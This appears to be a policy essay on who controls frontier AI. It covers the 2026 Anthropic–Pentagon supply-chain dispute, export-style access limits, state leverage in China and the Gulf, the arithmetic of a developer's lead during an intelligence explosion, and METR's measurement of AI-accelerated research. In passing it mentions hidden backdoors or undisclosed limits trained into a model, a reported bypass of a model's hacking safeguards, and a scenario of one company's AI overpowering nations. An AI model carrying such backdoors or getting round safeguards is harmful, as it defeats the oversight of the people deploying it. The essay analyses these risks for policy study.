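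Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have made Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, choose between the Pentagon and a company that they partly own and supply with compute. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers later read the designation much more narrowly and told the court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

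Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) points out in its appeal brief, and challenges to the designations went to different courts. One statute concerns the military's national security systems, and Anthropic fought the designation under it before Judge Lin in California. The other is a 2018 law on procurement security, which sends disputes straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Both rulings can therefore stand at once, though they are hard to reconcile on how far a court should defer to the Pentagon.

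The government gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that a hostile supplier could hide backdoors in a model or disable it during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic had sought an approval role in military decisions, questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and taken the argument to the press. The government's position also reflects a broader democratic argument that voters elect the president but not Anthropic's executives, and that a commander can't plan around a supplier's possible objections. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

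Lin rejected most of this on 27 August. The government had backed away from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Michael's "approval role" turned out to be Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its two restrictions if the department called. The account of the questioned operation was based on one remark by an unnamed executive, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection. That left the government's distrust, which rested largely on Anthropic's public criticism. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

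The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, leaned toward the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases in wartime, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that unpredictable AI and an untrusted supplier might be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, ruling that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

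In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

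On the facts, Lin's account is more convincing about models the military has already installed. The next model is harder to judge because only Anthropic can supply a new Claude, and the government feared that the company might train undisclosed limits into it, as Lawfare explains. The department and its cloud providers test each model before approving it, which makes hidden limits risky for a supplier but doesn't rule them out. The same worry applies to every AI company, so it is a better reason to keep several suppliers than to single out one that states its limits openly.

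The Pentagon never got Claude without the two restrictions, and Anthropic's stock market listing still went ahead. But the Pentagon did exclude Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the February ban. A military that can get a similar model elsewhere loses little when one company refuses. A refusal would matter far more if the company were well ahead of everyone else, but the government would then also have more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

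Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy on 5 June. The memorandum that called for government computing facilities also requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade AI that the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, but Amodei was worried about surveillance that is still lawful.

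### Deciding who may use a model

Three days before that memorandum, Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government a frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability, and officials help to choose the trusted partners. Early access gives the people who defend power grids and banks time to fix weaknesses before attackers can find them. The order contains an explicit statement that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

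On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched both off for everybody, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality.

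Officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on hacking, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow. The warning apparently came from Amazon, which is Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and reseller (Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the ban's legal basis was doubtful. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export, even on American soil. But a person who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's parameters or code, and the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The department's best counterargument is probably that access allows distillation,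 in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country.

A customer sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the requirement a week later (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Such a short-lived order can achieve its purpose before any judge rules on it.

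On 26 June OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". By 8 July Axios was reporting that the government had approved a wider launch, as Conner recounts in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Just Security, a legal and policy site, had argued that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a basis in statute, but officials did not need a statute here because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court.

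Conner accepts that presidents may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August without publishing it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing those models with other governments. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

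The framework also leaves out open-weight models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The US government can pressure a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The administration has asked for much less on safety. On 29 September, about 20 executives and investors signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment encourages companies to put internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended break-ins by their AI, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to a committee that Mark Zuckerberg described as each company's own board. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the directors. No public authority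 receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the commitment.

Trump also signed an order that day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so a federal contract for "super intelligence" may cover ordinary software.

### State funds and state leverage in China

Chinese public money reaches AI mainly through large investment funds. The third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and the finance ministry is its largest shareholder. In January 2025 the chip fund helped create a 60 billion yuan fund for AI. Two months later China's planning agency announced a venture fund intended to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. These figures are commitments and targets, so actual spending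 may be much lower.

City governments also invest. Zhipu, a leading model developer, has taken money from state funds in several cities. DeepSeek was funded by its founder's hedge fund and had no known state shareholder when it became famous in January 2025.

In China, a company with no state shareholder is less independent of the government than it would be elsewhere. A state entity owns 1% of an important Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, yet it can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A 2017 law obliges all organisations to assist state intelligence work. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion have also had to pass a security assessment. China thus openly requires something close to what the US government does informally.

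Officials can also stop a company's plans. In November 2020 they halted the $34 billion listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic also angered its government with criticism, but the company could sue, win in one court and still list its shares that year.

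The links between Chinese laboratories and the military are harder to establish. Under its policy of military–civil fusion, the Chinese state encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. The US government put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed this. Chinese military tender notices are better evidence where they exist, because they list the buyer, supplier and product.

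A state that can command a laboratory is not necessarily using it to pursue superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear set on racing for it. They point out that in 2024 an American commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people at most mental work.

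### Data centres in the Gulf

Gulf states supply money, land and electricity, and the United States controls access to the chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati technology company, agreed to build the first gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. An ownership table would list G42 separately from MGX, the fund with stakes in OpenAI and xAI, but Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, chairs both.

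The Emiratis agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to strengthen their rules against passing American technology to others. Companies have set conditions too. G42 had begun removing Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024 and took a board seat.

Saudi Arabia works through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

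A host government could cut off the electricity or send in the police, which gives it bargaining power over whoever runs the data centre. Replacing the chips without American permission would be much harder, and they become outdated within a few years. Hosting a model doesn't guarantee access to it either. The June order against Anthropic covered foreign nationals everywhere, so hosting the model in Abu Dhabi would not have exempted Emirati users.

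### Telling formal ownership from effective command

Even when a state fully owns a project, it may not be clear who within the state is in charge. In the Manhattan Project, the US government owned the plants that made the material for the atomic bomb, but companies ran them, including DuPont for a fee of one dollar. Congress formally controlled the money, but most members approved about $2 billion without knowing what it was for, because the War Department hid the funding inside larger army budgets.

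In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into waste in war spending, began asking about one of the Manhattan Project's sites. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop, and he did. Stimson told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb in February 1944 and a few senators that June. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. Congress did not put a civilian commission in charge of the program, or set up a congressional committee to oversee it, until August 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

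AI is much more visible than the atomic bomb was during the war, since companies sell it to the public and some file prospectuses. The rules for early government access are closer to the secrecy of the wartime bomb project, because the threshold is classified and several senators had to write to the administration to ask about the framework. A secret state programme to build superintelligence would resemble the bomb project even more closely.

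For any particular state and AI project, these questions help to separate ownership from command:

1. What do the state's shares allow it to do? Look for votes, vetoes and board seats. China's 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary comes with a director, while America's 9.9% of Intel does not.
2. How easily could the company replace the state's money? Anthropic could do without a $200 million contract. A developer that relies on a Gulf fund for its next data centre has less room to refuse.
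3. Who runs the copy in use, and who supplies the next version? Check whether the supplier can see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.
4. What can officials order under laws that already exist? Stead and Hobbs include the seizure of AI systems through "policy, force or coercion" among the ways that access could become unequal instantly.
5. Who could overrule the order, and how soon? Lin first blocked the government's measures against Anthropic four weeks after Trump announced the ban, and several agencies had cut off Claude within days.
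6. Which elected people outside the executive know the terms? If only a few legislators have seen them, formal oversight may mean very little.

When the answers differ, the party that can give an enforceable order fastest is usually in command, at least until a court intervenes.

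## Estimating how far ahead the first developer would be

Controlling the best AI project gives little advantage if a rival can do the same things a week later. People usually describe a lead in AI in months, but how much advantage a month gives depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. Similarly, a car one minute behind another is half a kilometre back at 30 km/h and two kilometres back at 120 km/h.

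### Cotra's argument about calendar gaps

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, applies this to the leading AI companies. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and published the argument on her own blog in June. It goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. Customers can swap ChatGPT for Claude without much trouble.
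2. At some point AI becomes about as good as people at AI research, and progress becomes much faster.
3. The runner-up may still be only a few months behind, but the leader now covers far more ground in those months.
4. The leader's AI could then be so strong that neither human institutions nor other companies' AI could defend against it. People might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude.
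5. The leader could sell this AI to the government, which would come to depend on it, or keep it in-house and develop weapons.

Cotra says only that there is "a good chance" of this, because step 3 depends on how much faster progress becomes. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, an earlier post (Cotra, 2026), suggests measuring the speedup by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work.

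People who expect a fast takeoff think software would improve itself for some months, then produce centuries' worth of technological progress in months or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI would also have to automate factories and chip-making before this self-improvement could get going, so the same progress would take years. Many sceptics expect only a modest speed-up, or none. A six-month lead could therefore put the first developer's weapons anywhere from six months to centuries ahead of everyone else's.

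### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one a fixed number of months behind the other. If capability grows exponentially, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant. For example, if capability doubles every six months, a developer with a three-month lead is always 1.41 times as capable as its rival.

The ratio does change if better AI speeds up its own improvement more than proportionally. A simple equation for this is dA/dt = kA^(1+e), where A is capability, k is a constant and e is greater than zero. It leads to the size of the lead in four steps:

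1. Rearrange the equation so that each small gain in A takes a time of dA / (kA^(1+e)).
2. Add up those times from the present level of A to infinity. The total is finite, 1/(ekA^e), so the curve becomes vertical on a definite date, T.
3. The time left is T − t, so A = (1/(ek(T − t)))^(1/e).
4. The follower is on the same curve L months later, so its blow-up date is T + L. Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives ((T + L − t)/(T − t))^(1/e).

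With e = 1, the formula gives these ratios:

| Time before the leader's date T | Ratio with a three-month lead | Ratio with a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1 month | 4 | 2 |

The follower never slows down in the table, and it is exactly as many months behind at the end as at the start.

The ratios also depend on e. For a given T, a smaller e makes them larger, because a curve with weaker feedback must already be climbing faster to blow up on the same date. In 2025 Forethought estimated that progress in the best models was equivalent to training compute growing more than 30-fold a year. Chips contributed about 4.5-fold, better training algorithms about threefold, and improvements after the main training run about threefold again. A curve growing 30-fold a year when T is twelve months away has an e of about 0.29.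 With that e, a three-month lead means a ratio of 2.1 twelve months before T and about 110 one month before.

At a growth rate of 30 times a year, a 110-fold gap is about 17 months of progress. A lead is better expressed in time than as a ratio, because AI capability has no natural unit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which has therefore risen exponentially. "Four times as capable" could describe a large gap on one scale and a small one on another.

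### Where the curve stops

No developer will reach infinite capability, so actual growth must fall below the curve before T. Suppose, with e = 1, that physical limits stop both developers at ten times the capability the leader had a year before T. The leader reaches that limit about five weeks before T, when it is 3.5 times as capable as the follower. If the limit is 100 times instead, the leader reaches it less than four days before T, and the ratio peaks at 26. In both cases the follower reaches the same limit three months after the leader, unless the leader has used those months to stop it.

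Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks a different limit may apply sooner. An AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help to build the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, capability can grow very fast but can't become infinite by a set date, because only a finite number of generations fit before then. For that to happen, generations would have to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

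Real rounds probably can't shrink like that. Better software around a model may take seconds to write, but a new training method takes months and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking each new system may become more expensive.

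Ord therefore finds it plausible that the rate of progress would rise from a human-speed exponential to a much faster machine-speed one, and then level off. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would grow during the change and then hold steady. If machines made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of human-speed progress. In the earlier example, where capability doubled every six months, the ratio would rise from 1.41 to 32. A huge lead therefore doesn't require a mathematical singularity. Ord lists a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind among the dangers, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

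Diminishing returns could prevent even this. In a standard economic model that Ord discusses, the exponent on A is 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help despite partly duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed supply of compute, growth is explosive only if λ is greater than β. If β is greater, leads shrink. With an exponent of one-half, capability grows with the square of time, so a developer three months ahead is 1.78 times as capable as its rival after one year, but only 1.11 times as capable after five. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a more extreme case, in which each improvement is half the size of the last, so a system could improve itself forever without even doubling its intelligence.

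It would be hard to tell which of these paths AI was on while it was happening. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential but still need not lead to a blow-up. Ord points out that measuring returns over any finite period can't settle the question, because the trend could change later. He suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times.

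### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that nobody has adequately supported the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person.

One of his reasons is that exponential growth in computing power has usually produced only linear gains in performance. A summary of his paper, posted on an online forum, gives as examples chess, Go, protein folding, and predictions of weather and oil reserves. The number of transistors on a circuit has also risen 33-million-fold in 50 years, but computers' intelligence has not increased nearly as much.

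Thorstad also rejects two well-known arguments for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability, such as those between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what people design. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Thorstad answers that Chalmers conflates this ability with intelligence. Bostrom argued that people, and later AI, would put enough effort into improving AI to make its intelligence rise steeply. Thorstad finds that many of Bostrom's examples describe rapid improvement without giving evidence for it, while others restate the hypothesis.

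Ord's point about chess ratings weakens the argument from linear gains, since the same results can look linear or exponential depending on the measure. The argument still has some force, because Thorstad can fairly ask the other side to name a measure that matters and has grown exponentially. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend.

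Thorstad's objections work best against predictions that intelligence will grow towards infinity. But a leading developer doesn't need a system thousands of times more intelligent than a person to get far ahead of its rivals. If its research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

Forecasters disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of one that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel says they agree that the difference is not huge, and that a plan is needed at either probability.

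### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on the current speed of AI progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

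METR's central estimate from benchmark scores is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

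Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the overall pace of progress is compatible with a company's staff saying that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than overall progress, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

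A tenfold gain in labour only doubled progress, which is evidence of strong diminishing returns but doesn't show that the acceleration will stop. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's own simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

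Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. According to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

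If every leading company is now moving at twice the old pace, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace. If only one company has doubled its pace and the others haven't changed, its lead grows by a year of old-pace progress every year. METR estimates that all developers together are moving at 1.4 times the old pace. This might mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

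The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist (2024) offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 and still updated. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had one such jump and led the field after it. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's jump came from the same training method as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning, adopted a year later.

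Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, though one of its four measures shows no acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, the new method mainly changed who was ahead. But METR saw Anthropic's internal data, so its view that AI explains most of the current speed deserves more weight than a guess based on public scores.

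### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

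That could mean an intelligence explosion is starting at OpenAI as well, or it could be a one-time recovery. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this was a recovery, OpenAI made up for two years of stalled pretraining in about six months because it already had the ideas and the chips. A rival that looks far behind could also catch up that quickly.

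Loss is also a poor guide to who is ahead. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) mentions the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December. METR has noticed that capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. It tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

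### Who has the compute, and how far behind open models are

The arithmetic so far assumes that the follower moves as fast as the leader, but a follower with fewer chips would probably be slower. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters they counted and China about 15%. Their data covered at most a fifth of the world's total and is now more than a year old. If progress rises with the square root of compute, having five times the computing power would make the United States a little over twice as fast as China, so China's lag would grow each year even if its researchers were just as good.

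Access to compute is less uneven within the United States, because the big cloud companies rent very large amounts of it to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that took the lead with rented chips would still depend on suppliers, such as Google, that compete with it.

Open-weight models show how far behind the frontier a group without its own laboratory would be. The best ones are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December. Moonshot had released it in October and published the weights twelve days later.

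Such comparisons understate the lag because they cover only models that the public can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones in-house. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in the same review of METR's findings, adds that these companies can also run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary customer. An outsider with an equally good model would still get much less work out of it.

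### What closes a gap

Followers can learn from a leader's models, papers, employees or stolen files. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a description of how it was trained. Followers can save more work through distillation, which means training their own models on the leader's answers. A leader can make both learning from its work and distillation harder by publishing less and keeping its best model in-house, but it then gives up sales of that model.

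Staff take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where most of the American laboratories are, doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Theft can also go unnoticed for a long time. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems over roughly a year. The companies take leaks seriously. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". But OpenAI decided to publish its loss figures, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they show competitors where it stands (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

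All these channels reduce how many months rivals lag behind, and they have probably done much to keep the leading companies close together, but they work at human speed. If AI progress became ten times faster and copying a breakthrough still took four months, the leader would make as much progress in that time as used to take more than three years. AI might speed up copying too, but only for rivals whose own AI was good enough to help.

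A shortage of compute would hold the leader back. Ten times the research labour would help much less if experiments still had to wait for chips, and a company can't build a chip factory in three months. The leader could still extend its lead by buying more of the existing chips than anyone else, and a company with the best AI to sell would probably have the money.

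## Working out the economic advantage and whether it would last

A developer with a large lead can rent its AI to customers or use it to compete with them. Either could be extremely profitable. The developer would keep more of the profit if no one else could sell something similar, and what it buys with that money would partly determine how long its advantage lasts.

### How a better model turns into income

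Suppose a company pays a clerk $50,000 a year, and an AI could do the same work with $500 of computing. If only one developer has such an AI, it can charge just under $50,000 and keep nearly all the saving. If two developers have equally good ones, they undercut each other until the price is close to $500. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The company then keeps the saving, at least until its competitors buy the same AI and force it to cut its own prices.

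Workers' wages can limit what even a monopolist charges for AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a single supplier selling AI to competing producers. As long as those producers use both AI and replaceable workers, the price of AI has to match what the workers would cost. If AI pushes their wages down, the monopolist has to charge less too.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how quickly competition eroded OpenAI's early lead. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had 69% of the generative AI market. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in under 18 months. Many observers thought the leading companies were barely covering their running costs.

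Customers can also keep some of the gains from replacing workers, because they own things the AI needs, such as factories, licences and private data. Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that most profits from past technologies went to the owners of whatever complemented them. Railways, for example, mostly enriched people who traded goods they could now move more cheaply.

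People who supply information are in a weaker position. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, and the profit goes to whoever can gather and process the most of it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and others negotiate jointly with AI companies over the use of their work. Joint bargaining would probably work best for new information, since developers already have the old material and can generate some training data themselves.

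A developer can spend its profits on more compute, which improves the next model and attracts more customers. Investors can interrupt this cycle by funding a rival. xAI had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra saw as a sign that anyone with enough money could enter the market. Chipmakers and cloud companies also take a share of developers' revenue. Anthropic, for example, spends more than half of its revenue on compute and infrastructure.

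Finally, the developer could keep its best AI to itself and enter other industries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes AI used inside a company from AI that runs the company itself. For example, a developer might sell $10 million of AI to a drug company with $100 million in sales. If it replaced the drug company, it could take the whole $100 million. The simulation doesn't yet include competition between AI-run and human-run companies, which the paper calls its most important missing piece.

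A developer has less reason to keep its AI for its own use when rivals are close behind. It gives up sales, still needs laboratories and factories, and may find that competitors have sold similar AI to the companies it hoped to replace. If its lead is large enough, no competitor can supply those companies with similar AI, and keeping the AI in-house could earn more than selling it.

### How many developers the market can support

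A frontier model costs a great deal to develop and relatively little to run, so each developer needs a large share of the market to recover its costs. Suppose customers pay developers a total of $80 billion a year above running costs, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support eight developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year while the $80 billion doubles, the market can support two developers after three years and one after four.

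Korinek and Vipra think rising costs push the market towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. By their figures, spending on training compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. But the market was also growing, and they couldn't say whether costs or the market would grow faster.

AI can be compared with digital platforms, where many companies lost money for years before one or a few came to dominate. AI has similar economies of scale, and its users are also reluctant to switch. However, someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when other people join, unlike someone on a social network. Data from users helps improve models, but if the value of extra data falls quickly as a company collects more, lagging companies can benefit more from it than the leader.

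Platforms also had no equivalent of AI speeding up AI research, a process that could let the leader keep widening its lead until it has a monopoly. Low prices today are therefore weak evidence about what happens after AI does most AI research.

One standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share. Four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain:

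| Part of the supply chain | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19%, one company | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 |

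A market split equally among about nine companies would score 1,150. This score comes from a single platform that passes requests to many models, so it may not represent the whole market. Grouping the models by their developers' home countries gives a score of 5,539, because nearly all of them come from the United States and China.

If one developer's lead grew, the companies near the bottom of the table could still take some of the profit or supply its rivals. They could also help entrench the leader by selling it most of what they make.

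### Why income would shift from wages to capital

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, ask what happens to everyone who lives mainly on wages. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Most economists think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital, meaning everything productive except human labour, has needed people to operate it. A worker's third hammer is less useful than the first two, so returns fall as hammers accumulate, and wages rise because more hammers need hands. A standard way to write this is:

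capital income ÷ wages = c × (K/L)^ρ

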